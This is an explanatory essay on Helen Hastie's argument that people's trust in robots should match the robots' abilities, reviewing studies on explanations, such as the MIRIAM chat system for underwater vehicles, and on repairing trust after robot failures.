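# Helen Hastie's argument for appropriate trust in robots

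## What Hastie means by appropriate trust

Helen Hastie is a computer scientist who studies how people communicate with robots and how much they trust them. She argues that people should trust a robot as much as its abilities warrant, and that explanations of the robot's behaviour can help them do so. Much of her work concerns machines that their operators cannot see, such as underwater vehicles and the robots that inspect offshore energy sites. She took her doctorate at Edinburgh's Centre for Speech Technology Research and has worked at AT&T, Lockheed Martin and Heriot-Watt University. The University of Edinburgh announced in *Professor Helen Hastie appointed the new Head of School of Informatics* (2023) that she would become head of the school that August. Her profile at the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics, *Prof. Helen Hastie*, lists this as her current post, and says she also holds a chair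 in human-robot interaction.

At Heriot-Watt, Hastie led the Node on Trust, a project that began in 2020 with partners at Imperial College London and the University of Manchester. It was part of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme of UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. An autonomous system here is a machine that makes decisions and acts on them without human intervention. According to the University of Southampton's *Centre for trustworthy autonomous systems*, the whole programme cost £33 million and aimed at systems "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice". FutureScot's *Heriot-Watt's National Robotarium to lead on developing the robots of the future* gives the Node's share as about £3 million, but Heriot-Watt University's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* lists a total award of £3.8 million.

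Hastie described the project as resting on three "pillars of trust" in the abstract of a talk at the University of Edinburgh's *Governance Node Seminar*. The researchers would build computational models of human trust, including models of a person's beliefs and intentions. They would adapt those models to cope with errors and uncontrolled settings, and test the results with users in realistic scenarios across several industries.

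### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The vocabulary predates the project and comes from research on automation in cockpits, factories and ships. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent may be a machine. Reliance is what the person then does, such as following a robot's advice or leaving it to finish a job alone. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because other things also affect behaviour. For example, an operator may trust a controller but still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on. Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves trust, whatever people think of it.

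Appropriate trust, also called calibrated trust, matches what a system can do in the situation at hand. Over-trust means expecting more than the system can deliver. It leads to misuse, in which people rely on a machine where they should not. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, means expecting less than the system can deliver, and it leads to disuse. They cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

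The words "in the situation at hand" matter because a person's trust can match a machine's average capability and still be too high or too low in every situation. Lee and See distinguish two aspects of trust that can go wrong. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the machine's capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust.

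In an invented example, an underwater robot inspects pipelines and succeeds on 90% of dives in clear water and 50% in murky water. Ana expects it to succeed 70% of the time in both. Ben expects 90% in clear water and 50% in murky water. The gap is each person's expected success rate minus the robot's actual rate, in percentage points.

| | Clear water | Murky water | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
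| Actual success | 90% | 50% | |
| Ana expects | 70% (gap −20) | 70% (gap +20) | 0 |
| Ben expects | 90% (gap 0) | 50% (gap 0) | 0 |

Ana under-trusts the robot in clear water and over-trusts it in murky water, but the two gaps cancel when averaged. If a researcher asked both of them what share of a mixed day's dives would succeed, with half the dives in each kind of water, both would correctly say 70%.

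Suppose the robot makes 50 dives in each kind of water and fails 5 times in clear water and 25 times in murky water. Ana and Ben each send a human diver to repeat any inspection that they think the robot had less than an 80% chance of completing properly. Ana sends the diver out 100 times, including 45 times to redo clear-water work that the robot had done properly. Ben sends the diver out 50 times and catches 25 of the 30 failures. If the threshold is 60% instead, Ben does the same, but Ana never sends the diver and misses all 30 failures. Her belief that the robot is equally reliable in both kinds of water therefore leads to disuse at the 80% threshold and misuse at the 60% threshold.

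Good resolution does not guarantee good calibration, either. Someone who expected 70% in clear water and 30% in murky water would judge the effect of the water correctly but underestimate the robot by 20 points in both conditions.

### Hastie's version of the idea

Hastie has written about "the appropriate level of trust" since at least 2017. That year, she and two colleagues wrote about an autonomous underwater vehicle and said that such systems must instil this level of trust if operators and society are to accept them. The undated abstract of her inaugural lecture at Heriot-Watt University uses the same phrase and names dialogue and explanations as ways to establish and maintain that level. *Transparency in HRI* (2021), which she wrote with Birthe Nesset, David Robb and José Lopes, uses the phrase "the appropriate amount of trust" (HRI stands for human-robot interaction). In *Teaching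 robots and humans to trust each other*, published in The Scotsman on 5 July 2022, Hastie wrote that only "the appropriate level of trust" would bring greater acceptance of robots and their adoption in daily life.

These phrases don't show which mistake worries her more, but her public statements dwell on trust that people lose. When the Node was launched, she spoke of situations where trust is "typically lost unnecessarily", which is under-trust (Edinburgh Centre for Robotics, *ECR Staff to lead Research Nodes*). The abstract of a November 2021 talk, *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems and Social Robotics*, describes her subject as how trust is "established, lost and regained", and the Scotsman article raises the question of how a robot that has given wrong directions in a maze can win back a person's trust. *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Robb, Liu and Hastie, 2023)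 states both dangers most clearly: users need a correct picture of what a system can and cannot do, "so that the system is not undertrusted or overtrusted".

Others proposed the idea before Hastie. Her 2017 paper cites *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* (2013), in which Ososky, Schuster and colleagues argue that trust in a robot teammate should be "appropriately calibrated rather than simply maximized". They were writing about soldiers working with robots on patrols and bomb disposal, and wanted them to bring "a healthy dose of skepticism" along with their trust.

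Ososky and colleagues also distinguish trust in a robot's ability from trust in its intentions, which is the belief that it works for its team's benefit and does not deceive them. A person can have either without the other. Hastie's formulations mostly concern ability. The robots in her examples get stuck, run low on power or give bad directions, and the question is whether the user knows when to expect these problems.

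What she adds is an emphasis on explanation as the means, and a programme of experiments on it. She has not published the argument as a numbered list, but her papers and talks support this reconstruction:

1. How far people trust a robot affects how they use it.
2. Too much trust does harm, and so does too little.
3. Trust depends on a person's mental model of the robot.
4. Explanations can correct that mental model.
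5. Designers should therefore make robots explain themselves in ways that bring trust into line with ability.

A mental model is a person's internal picture of what a system does and how it works. People use it to predict what the system will do next, and they often base it on weak evidence. Ososky and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants assumed that a robot that spoke Chinese knew more about Chinese landmarks than one that spoke English. They even say that appropriate trust depends more on the user's mental model than on the robot's actual reliability. Hastie's own experiments address steps 3 and 4. She takes steps 1 and 2 largely from earlier research, and both are slightly less certain than they seem.

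### Does trust govern use?

Lee and See find in both field and laboratory studies that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not. They also warn that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job unaided also affect reliance, and risk can override both. Ososky and colleagues point out that a soldier might always send a robot to a bomb, even if he was sure he could disarm it himself.

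*Overtrusting robots* (2021), a review by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, describes two experiments that are harder to reconcile with step 1. In one, by Salem and colleagues, a robot behaved erratically and then made odd requests, some of which involved damaging property or leaking information. Participants judged the faulty robot less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were just as willing to do what it asked. In the other, by Robinette and colleagues, people in a realistic emergency tended to follow a robot instead of the emergency signs, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier.

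Aroyo and colleagues discuss both as cases of over-trust. If trust is an attitude, that label fits the Salem result badly, because the participants' attitude moved in the right direction but their behaviour didn't change. Perhaps they were relying on the experimenters, not the robot, to keep anything from going seriously wrong. That would make the result less alarming for real workplaces, but correcting only the participants' opinion of the robot would still not have changed what they did. Step 1 therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the argument needs, which is that better-matched trust will often improve reliance. Experimenters have to measure reliance separately to find out whether it has improved.

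### Are both errors harmful?

The Royal Majesty and the paper mills show that both kinds of harm occur, but each is a single case from conventional automation. They cannot show how common either error is among people who work with robots. Evidence on robots is thinner. Aroyo and colleagues describe research on the effects of excessive trust in robots as quite new. On distrust, *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), a paper from a different research group, notes that people who do not trust a robot may interfere with it needlessly and fail to use its full capabilities.

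Step 2 is not a warning against people who trust readily. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure people's general readiness to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, those who scored high detected 53.4% of its failures, and those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can currently do. If so, the harm comes from a mismatch between trust and the machine's abilities, and a generally trusting disposition is not a sign of that mismatch.

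Over-trust and under-trust rarely do equal harm. An undetected crack might cause an oil spill, while an unnecessary dive might cost a day's wages. There is still good reason to aim for accurate expectations, because a user who has them can be cautious without under-trusting the robot. In the invented example, Ben can insist on a 95% chance of success before he skips the human check. He will then send a diver after every robot dive while still believing exactly what is true about the robot, and he can relax the rule for a less critical pipe without revising his beliefs. Ana can't do this, because she expects the same performance in clear and murky water, and no rule based on that expectation can separate the two. When accuracy is out of reach, a designer has to choose which way users will err. "Appropriate" gives no guidance there, so the designer has to weigh the harm each error would do.

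### The adoption objection

Hastie regularly presents appropriate trust as a route to wider use of robots. At the launch of the Node, she said its goal was "to increase adoption" and to maximise the benefits of autonomous systems. When the University of Edinburgh announced her appointment, it described her research as a search for the best way to communicate with robots "to maximise adoption". After warning about under-trust and over-trust, Robb and colleagues predict that correct mental models will increase adoption.

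Whether accurate trust raises or lowers total use of robots depends on whether people underrate or overrate them to begin with. A person who correctly understands a poor robot will use it less. If Ana learns the truth about how the robot performs in murky water, she has reason to rely on it less there than before. The promise of more adoption therefore assumes that people mostly underrate robots. Robb and colleagues offer some support for that assumption when they note that people generally trust robots less when the robots are remote. But this is under-trust only if remote robots deserve more trust than they get, which the comparison does not establish. The experiments in which people obeyed faulty robots suggest over-trust instead.

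The best reply draws on Ososky and colleagues, for whom a person trusts a robot appropriately by giving it the parts of a task that it does better or more safely and keeping the rest. By that standard, Ben is a success for adoption even though he double-checks every murky dive, because he has found work he can leave to the robot. Because he expects it to fail in murky water, he may also be less disappointed when it does, and so less likely to give up on it. Ososky and colleagues describe a study of a diagnostic aid whose reliability fell from 100% to 80%. Its users rated its reliability lower than people did whose aid had been 80% reliable all along. They also cite evidence that a warning about a robot's limitations reduces the damage when it makes a mistake.

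Accurate trust and lasting adoption plausibly go together for robots that do something well. But if a robot is worse than the alternative at every task, people with appropriate trust would not use it. Hastie's two aims, accurate trust and adoption, conflict in that case, and if the principle is that trust should match ability, accurate trust has to take priority. The conflict also affects how to interpret an experiment in which an explanation makes people trust a robot more. A project that seeks adoption would probably see the increase as a success, but by Hastie's own standard it is one only if the participants had been underestimating the robot.

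## How explanations change a user's understanding of a robot

*Trust Triggers for Multimodal Command and Control Interfaces* (Hastie, Liu and Patron, 2017) bears most directly on step 3, the claim that trust depends on a person's mental model. The study compared two ways of following an autonomous underwater vehicle: a system that reported only in language, and a multimodal interface, which presents information in more than one form. Users had a clearer mental model with the multimodal interface, and their trust was related to how clear that model was. The researchers also studied "trust triggers", events that change how far a person trusts the vehicle. Anomalous sensor readings changed trust noticeably, and in what the researchers judged "an appropriate manner".

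The association between trust and clarity doesn't show which leads to the other. A clear picture of a vehicle may lead people to trust it, but people who already trust a vehicle may also feel that they understand it. The result on sensor readings is closer to what Hastie's principle requires, because an odd reading is evidence about how well the vehicle is working at that moment. Still, trust can change in the right direction but by too much or too little.

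Testing step 4, the claim that explanations correct the mental model, requires experiments that vary the explanations. Hastie and her colleagues ran one with experts in 2018, using a chat system called MIRIAM, and another with lay people in 2023.

### How MIRIAM answers "why" and "why not"

An operator typically sees a remote robot as a moving dot on a map display. Underwater, acoustic links carry little data, and a vehicle may depart from its plan when the current changes or its sensors detect something new. MIRIAM runs beside the map and answers typed questions about the mission. Hastie's group developed it with SeeByte, which makes the map display and the vehicles' autonomy software. *Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) describes MIRIAM in detail.

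*Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes how MIRIAM produces explanations. An expert watches recorded missions and says aloud what the vehicle is doing and why. The researchers turn this narration into a decision tree that connects each behaviour to its possible reasons, with general reasons near the top and details further down. When an operator asks a "why" question, MIRIAM uses the tree and the mission's current status and history to find the reasons that could apply and estimate how probable each one is. It then uses a template to state each reason and label its confidence as high (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) or low (below 40%). The team used templates because military and energy-sector customers prefer wording that does not vary.

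Suppose an operator sees the vehicle spiralling up and asks why. MIRIAM gives two possible reasons, both with medium confidence: the vehicle is getting a GPS fix, or it is moving to its safe depth of 5 metres. Once the vehicle has reached its survey area, the operator asks again. MIRIAM now has more data and gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence.

A "why not" question reveals the rules the vehicle follows. If the operator asks why it is not getting a GPS fix, MIRIAM may reply that the vehicle is not allowed to get one on the way to its next objective. The team chose these two kinds of question because Lim and colleagues had found in 2009 that answers to both improved people's understanding of a system. However, only the "why" answers increased trust, which poses a difficulty for step 3. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) similarly found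 that explanations helped people evaluate an AI system's plans more accurately but had little effect on their trust in it.

Users told MIRIAM's developers informally that phrases such as "it is likely" might reduce confidence in the system, and the developers concluded that such phrases might not suit high-risk work. That is a weak reason to avoid them if the goal is appropriate trust, because an operator should be less confident in MIRIAM's explanation of why a vehicle is surfacing when that explanation is uncertain. The stated confidence needs to be accurate, but neither paper on these explanations reports how often a "high confidence" reason proved correct.

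### Many brief reasons

Later in 2018 the same team tested what an explanation should contain. In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) recruited 21 people who worked on software for underwater vehicles, including operators and engineers, and assigned seven to each of three conditions. They varied the explanations' soundness (how detailed each reason was) and completeness (how many of the possible reasons were given). In the "spiralling up" example, the detailed reason was that the vehicle was getting a GPS fix at the start of its survey to improve the quality of the data. The brief version mentioned only the GPS fix. The researchers left out the fourth combination, a single brief reason, because it would omit too much to be useful.

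Participants watched three videos of missions with the chat alongside. After each video they rated, from 1 to 7, how much the explanations had increased their understanding of how such vehicles work and, separately, of what the vehicles in the video were doing. The mental-model score is the average of the two ratings. At the end they filled in a trust questionnaire.

| Average score | Many detailed reasons | One detailed reason | Many brief reasons |
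| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the vehicles work (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
| What they were doing (out of 7) | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Mental model (out of 7) | 5.31 | 5.00 | 5.86 |
| Worth reading (out of 7) | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Trust | 76.7% | 68.4% | 72.0% |

Participants who were given many brief reasons had the best mental-model scores, and the differences were statistically significant. An earlier study of song recommendations, by Kulesza and colleagues, had favoured explanations with many detailed reasons. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that their own participants already knew the details and found them redundant or tiring. They also give a plausible explanation for the single-reason results. In one video, the most likely reason changed between the first answer and the second. People who had seen only the first reason would have thought the system had changed its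 mind, while the others had seen both possibilities from the start.

Trust was highest in the group given many detailed reasons, but that group did not have the best understanding. This result does not support step 3, but it does not refute it either, because the differences in trust were not significant. Trust scores in the group given many brief reasons had a standard deviation of 13.8 percentage points, about three times the gap in trust between that group and the most trusting one.

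A more serious weakness of the mental-model scores is that participants rated their own understanding and nobody tested it. A clear but false explanation could have earned a 7. Participants had also rated their prior knowledge of the vehicles above 6 out of 7, so the study can't show whether an explanation would correct a bad mental model. The study also had no group without explanations. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie, 2020) later described the improvement as marginal.

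In the *Keep Me in the Loop* study, Robb and colleagues tested understanding by asking 16 expert users questions at intervals as they followed a simulated mission. They used the accuracy of the answers to measure how well the users were keeping track of the mission.

### Knowing why a robot failed

In the 2023 study, Robb and colleagues used a test of that kind to study explanations. They showed online participants videos of a simulated inspection robot moving around a gas station. Each person saw two successful missions, for practice, and five failures. After each video, participants chose from a list what had happened and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read the robot's explanation and answered again. The difference between the two sets of answers shows how reading the explanation changed their accuracy and confidence. The researchers analysed 238 sets of responses.

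Each participant saw one of five styles of explanation. The examples below are for a mission that failed because the battery was low.

| Style | Content of the explanation | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | The robot's goal was to move from A to B | Little | Little |
| Action | It could not navigate its planned path | Slight fall | Little |
| Action and history | It set off, slowed to a stop and could not continue | Slight fall | Rise |
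| Circumstances | It had been working hard and was low on power | Rise | Rise |
| Circumstances and history | It set off, then slowed to a stop because it was low on power | Rise | Rise |

The two slight falls in accuracy were not statistically significant, but all the rises in the table were. The explanation that gave actions and history therefore made people surer of their diagnosis without making it more accurate. Robb and colleagues call this misplaced confidence and warn that it could have serious consequences in real operations. Perhaps a step-by-step account feels like an explanation even when it only repeats what the viewer has just watched.

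The researchers had adapted the explanation styles from *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021), in which participants diagnosed faults in robots that shared their surroundings. In that study, including history improved fault identification on average across explanations with and without circumstances. The 2023 result suggests that such an average can hide a combination that works badly.

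This is better evidence for step 4 than the experts' ratings, because participants could answer incorrectly. The test was still easy, because the explanations that improved accuracy named the cause of the failure, and participants then had to identify what had happened. Someone who read that the robot was low on power needed only to believe it to answer correctly. The researchers wrote every explanation by hand, knowing the true cause, so the gain shows that lay people can absorb a correct diagnosis but not that they would spot an incorrect one.

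Trust was highest among people who read about both circumstances and history, and lowest in the control group. The first group's trust was significantly higher than that of the control group or the people who read the action style. Robb and colleagues conclude that explanations can help maintain trust and rebuild it after an error. But they measured trust only once, at the end, so their data cannot show it falling and recovering.

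### How much trust did the robot deserve?

These studies measured how much people trusted a machine, but not how much they should have trusted it. In the 2023 study, every group watched the same robot succeed on two missions and fail on five, yet some groups trusted it more than others. A rise in trust is an improvement only if people had been underestimating the robot, and the questionnaire scores cannot show whether they had. Robb and colleagues write that it is key to "manage trust so that it is appropriate", but they then name the fullest explanation as the best method for increasing trust. For a robot that failed most of its missions, that could amount to recommending too much trust.

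They can reply that the explanations were not mere persuasion, because the fullest one improved accuracy as well as trust. Their design also revealed a misleading style, giving action and history, which raised confidence but did not produce significantly more trust than the control. This is a fair defence. But the style that gave circumstances without history also improved accuracy without raising trust significantly above the control, so trust did not follow accuracy closely enough for one to be used as a measure of the other.

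A person can know exactly why a robot stopped without knowing how often it will stop. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates these two kinds of knowledge. Participants saw requests for household tasks, such as moving a bottle to a refrigerator door, together with various combinations of real performance data. Some saw the robot's estimated success rate for a task, some a description of its most likely failure, and some the same facts about a similar task. All participants rated their confidence that the robot would succeed, then watched a video of an attempt. The researchers chose between success and failure videos according to the robot's real success rate.

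Most participants said that descriptions of failures were useful, but only the estimated success rate significantly improved their predictions. People who had it were right 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so a person who always predicted success would have done at least as well. This comparison is slightly unfair to the participants, because the researchers counted neutral answers as predictions of failure. Still, the experiment suggests that knowing how a robot fails does little to help people predict whether it will fail next time, which they need to do to trust it appropriately.

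Hastie's materials could support a similar test. After reading about the low battery, participants could predict the outcome of new missions, some with a full battery and some with a nearly empty one. If the explanation had improved their calibration, the difference between their predictions for the two kinds of mission would roughly match the difference in the robot's actual success rates. Researchers can also compare people's trust in individual answers with whether those answers are correct. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) did this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* and found that one-sided explanations made people accept an AI system's right and wrong answers alike.

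People may also understand a robot better without acting differently. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video in which a healthcare robot reminds a user to take medication at 4 pm, although the user remembers 5 pm. For half of them, the robot explained that someone had changed the schedule from an iPad through the family's shared account. The explanation changed what people thought had gone wrong. With it, 22% thought the user was the most likely source of the mismatch, compared with 50% without it, and 35% thought someone else had changed the information, compared with about 5%. Yet it had no significant effect on their decision about which time to follow. Of those who chose one of the two times, 68% chose the robot's.

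Wang and colleagues describe this as a tendency to over-trust. Whether that label is right depends on which time was correct, and an edit from a family account doesn't establish that, so the missing benchmark is a problem here too. Either way, the result is a problem for Hastie's argument, because the explanation changed the mental model just as step 4 predicts, but reliance stayed much the same.

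### An expert's account of the machine

MIRIAM's reasons come from an expert who watched recordings of the vehicle and may not know how its software reached a decision. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues present this as an advantage, because their method works with any kind of control software, including deep learning, and "distances the reasoning from the low-level design" of the vehicle. But if two vehicles with different software behaved identically in the recordings, an expert would explain them the same way, even if they would behave differently in conditions nobody had recorded.

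The choice of expert adds to the difficulty. The narrator comes from the same pool as the operators, so Chiyah Garcia and colleagues expect the explanations to fit the operators' mental models and assumptions. That should make the explanations easy to follow, but Step 4 requires them to correct a mental model, and explanations built on shared assumptions will tend to confirm it. If the experts share a mistake, MIRIAM will repeat it, and operators who already believe it may well say that the explanation helped.

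In MIRIAM's defence, an operator deciding whether to intervene doesn't need a description of the code. A functional mental model, of what the vehicle does and when, may be enough. MIRIAM also checks the narrated reasons against mission data, which is how it rules out one of two possible reasons for spiralling up. An expert probably also knows the operating rules, such as the ban on GPS fixes in transit. This defence would be less persuasive for a fault the expert has never seen, or for a vehicle whose behaviour comes from a trained neural network. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) raises a related worry that the explanations language models write for robots can convince people without reflecting the robot's internal reasoning.

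One alternative is to generate explanations from the structure that selects the robot's actions. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, did this for programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Software derived the reasons from a tree of the program's goals and plans, and these were then translated into English by hand. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations, another got none, and a third got contrastive explanations, which give only the reasons for doing one thing instead of another. Winikoff analysed 104 responses.

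Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. Median scores for the two machines were 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5 with contrastive explanations, and 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. This fits the 2018 finding that experts did better with less detail. However, a contrastive explanation leaves out reasons that don't bear on the question, whereas MIRIAM's single-reason version left out possibilities that were still open, and it had the lowest scores.

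Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. The full explanations came from the machines' own goals and plans, but in two of the six scenarios, people who read them were significantly less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. If both machines are trustworthy, as Winikoff believes, the full explanations made people's judgement worse. Winikoff suspects that they were too long or too complex.

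## How robot failures reduce trust and what repairs it

After a robot fails, its designer may want people to trust it as much as before, to keep using it, or to expect from it what it can now do. Researchers call efforts towards any of these aims "trust repair", but only accurate expectations count as appropriate trust. Suppose Ben correctly expects the underwater robot to complete 90% of its clear-water dives, then sees one fail and lowers his estimate to 60%. If this was one of the 10% of dives that ordinarily fail, a message that brings him back to 90% corrects his under-trust. If the robot's sonar has broken and it now completes only 50% of these dives, his 60% is already too high, and the same message would increase his over-trust. His employer could also restore use by ordering him to send the robot out, without changing what he expects of it.

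### Errors by a triage robot

*Transparency in HRI* reports an experiment about a robot that triages suspected Covid-19 patients when they arrive at a hospital. The robot's errors lowered trust, and the size of the effect depended on how transparent the interaction was. High transparency also led participants to make better-informed decisions about their health.

The result about decisions matters more for Hastie's principle than the result about trust. A health decision can be good or bad regardless of what the patient thinks of the robot, so it provides a standard that a trust score doesn't. The decision result is also more encouraging than the medication experiment by Wang and colleagues, where an explanation changed what people believed but not what they decided. Transparency can even improve decisions while lowering trust. A transparent robot may give a patient enough information to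 notice a serious mistake, and the patient should then trust it less than an opaque robot whose identical mistake went unnoticed. A designer who looked only at trust scores would count that lower trust against transparency.

*Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* (2022) used a triage scenario again to compare ways of measuring trust. Two established questionnaires and a single question proved equally sensitive to changes in trust, at least where the breaks in trust were distinct. A single question is therefore useful for studies in a working hospital or factory, where nobody has time to fill in a long form after each failure. However, it can't separate different kinds of trust as a questionnaire can. One of the two questionnaires is based on a definition of trust that covers both performance (ability and reliability) and morality (honesty, integrity and benevolence), according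 to the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024). A robot's failure can damage one of these kinds of trust and leave the other almost unchanged.

### Apologies, warnings and promises

In *Robot Broken Promise?* (2023), Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, including Hastie, studied a robot whose words and gestures disagreed, as they would if it said "left" while pointing right. The robot failed repeatedly in an online study, and the researchers compared a general apology with apologies that added a warning or a promise. The mismatch lowered trust overall. Trust fell significantly more when the robot broke a promise than when it gave the general apology.

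It is reasonable for trust to fall further when a robot breaks a promise, because the person has learned both that the robot still fails and that its statements about its future behaviour are unreliable. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which reviews research on repair, likewise treats promises as a potential liability because trust drops sharply when a robot fails to keep one.

If a robot still has the fault, an apology that warns "this may happen again" gives people a reason to keep their expectations low. A designer who wants calibrated trust would naturally choose this warning, even if it wins back less trust at first than a promise does. To test whether it works, researchers would have to ask people how often they expect the failure to recur, as well as how much they trust the robot.

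A follow-up, *Broken Trust* (2024), replaced the robot with a human actor. The actor's first mismatch lowered trust significantly, but repeating it did not, whichever repair strategy the actor used. With the robot, the choice of strategy did affect trust after a repeated failure. Perhaps people already have a settled idea of what another person can do, so they treat a muddled gesture as a slip, but judge an unfamiliar robot mostly by its performance and what it says about that performance. If so, the wording of an apology affects trust more when it comes from a robot than from a person, and can also mislead people more.

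*Building and breaking trust* (Nesset, 2025), a doctoral thesis that Hastie co-supervised, reports five studies, including a comparison of trust measures and the experiments on mismatched words and gestures. The last two studies examine people's attitudes to artificial "trust", the trust that a robot appears to place in them. Nesset also investigates whether trust between people and robots can be transactional, presumably meaning that one side gives trust in return for the other's. By Hastie's standard, it would be hard to justify raising trust this way. If the underwater robot told Ana that it trusted her and she trusted it more in return, she would still know nothing new about how it performs in murky water.

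### When the robot keeps failing

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert at the University of Michigan tested four responses to failure: apologies, denials, explanations and promises. The 240 participants worked with a robot that made three mistakes. Wadley (2023), in *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes*, reports that none of these responses fully repaired trust after the third mistake. A later research plan from the same line of work, *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), adds that apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well after repeated mistakes, and denials did worst. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reasonably questions the design because trust may not have had time to recover before the robot's next mistake.

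Wadley presents the result as a loss because robots get no chance to learn from their mistakes and people miss the benefits. That would be under-trust, but the result doesn't show that people trusted the robots too little. A robot that has made three mistakes in one session is probably less reliable than a newcomer would assume. Unless the robot has changed, people who returned to their initial trust would be ignoring what they had seen.

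*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (Nagy, Khavas and colleagues, 2025) describes an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly let its human partner down, either by performing badly or by acting immorally. The robot then apologised, denied the fault, explained it, offered compensation or stayed silent. Acting immorally did more damage than performing badly to moral trust and to people's willingness to work with the robot again. Compensation was the most effective response, and it also reduced people's discomfort.

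Compensation can give people a good reason to keep using a robot without giving them reason to think it more reliable. If the robot's owner pays for every failed dive, Ben might sensibly send the robot into murky water again while still expecting, correctly, that it will fail half the time. If the payment persuaded him that the robot would succeed more often, he would be over-trusting it. A questionnaire about trust in general may not distinguish between these two reactions.

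### Errors and choices

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how an explanation repairs trust. In a computer game, 44 students followed a virtual guide on two military scouting missions. The guide was supposed to detect explosives. For half the students it was a human soldier, and for the other half it was a four-legged robot, which an experimenter secretly controlled from the next room. On each mission the guide avoided one explosive, but a second later went off a few metres ahead, without hurting anyone. After one mission's explosion, the guide admitted an error: "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." After the other's, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time.

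The students rated the guide's ability, its benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and its integrity at three points in each mission. The averages below, out of 5, combine ratings of the human and robotic guides, because the researchers found no difference between them.

| Explanation and quality rated | After the first success | After the explosion | After the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
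| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The ratings of the guide's benevolence changed in the right directions. A weak sensor doesn't imply bad intentions, so students who had suspected the guide of being careless with their safety had reason to rate it higher, while those who learned that it had knowingly exposed them to danger had reason to rate it lower. A single overall trust score would not have shown this difference.

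The recovery in perceived ability is harder to justify, because the guide had just said that its sensor could not detect the explosive and had not said that anyone had fixed it. Kox and colleagues had expected this admission to hinder recovery. They suggest that it worked as an apology, or that it showed a capacity to learn. Comments from some students point to another possibility, that they judged the guide separately from its sensor. That distinction makes sense for a soldier carrying a faulty device, who could pick up a better one. It is much less helpful with a robot, because someone following it through a minefield depends on its sensor as much as on its software.

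Every version of the missions included an explanation, so some of the recovered confidence in the guide's ability may have come from walking on safely for a while. That could not explain why perceived benevolence moved in opposite directions. Kox and colleagues "strive for calibrated trust rather than maximum trust" and regard a fall in trust after a malfunction as useful. By that standard their result should cause some concern, because confidence in the guide's ability rose when it disclosed an unrepaired weakness.

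### A robot that estimates trust

Hastie's project at Heriot-Watt proposed that a robot should detect when a person's trust has changed and respond. Hastie wrote in her Scotsman article that people reveal their needs and emotional state through what they say, how they say it and their body language. She argued that a robot would need a cognitive model of human behaviour to judge whether it had lost someone's trust by giving them wrong directions in a maze.

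The idea draws on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. In *Exploring Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Romeo, McKenna and colleagues (2022) compared three robot personas in an online maze task. One was neutral, one explained its reasoning in technical terms, and one mimicked theory of mind. The third persona influenced people's decisions and their trust in a way that better matched the robot's competence.

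Unlike most researchers studying repair, Romeo and colleagues judged trust by how well it matched what the robot could do. Rossi, Andriella and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Effect of Theory of Mind on People’s Trust*, started from the belief that a robot with theory of mind can gain people's trust even if it occasionally makes errors. A persona that wins trust regardless of errors would be a poor tool for calibrating trust. The result of Romeo and colleagues supports using the persona for calibration, but only partly, because a robot that mimics theory of mind need not estimate anyone's trust. Their experiment shows the effect of a way of talking, and a robot would still need a way to tell when trust was too high or too low.

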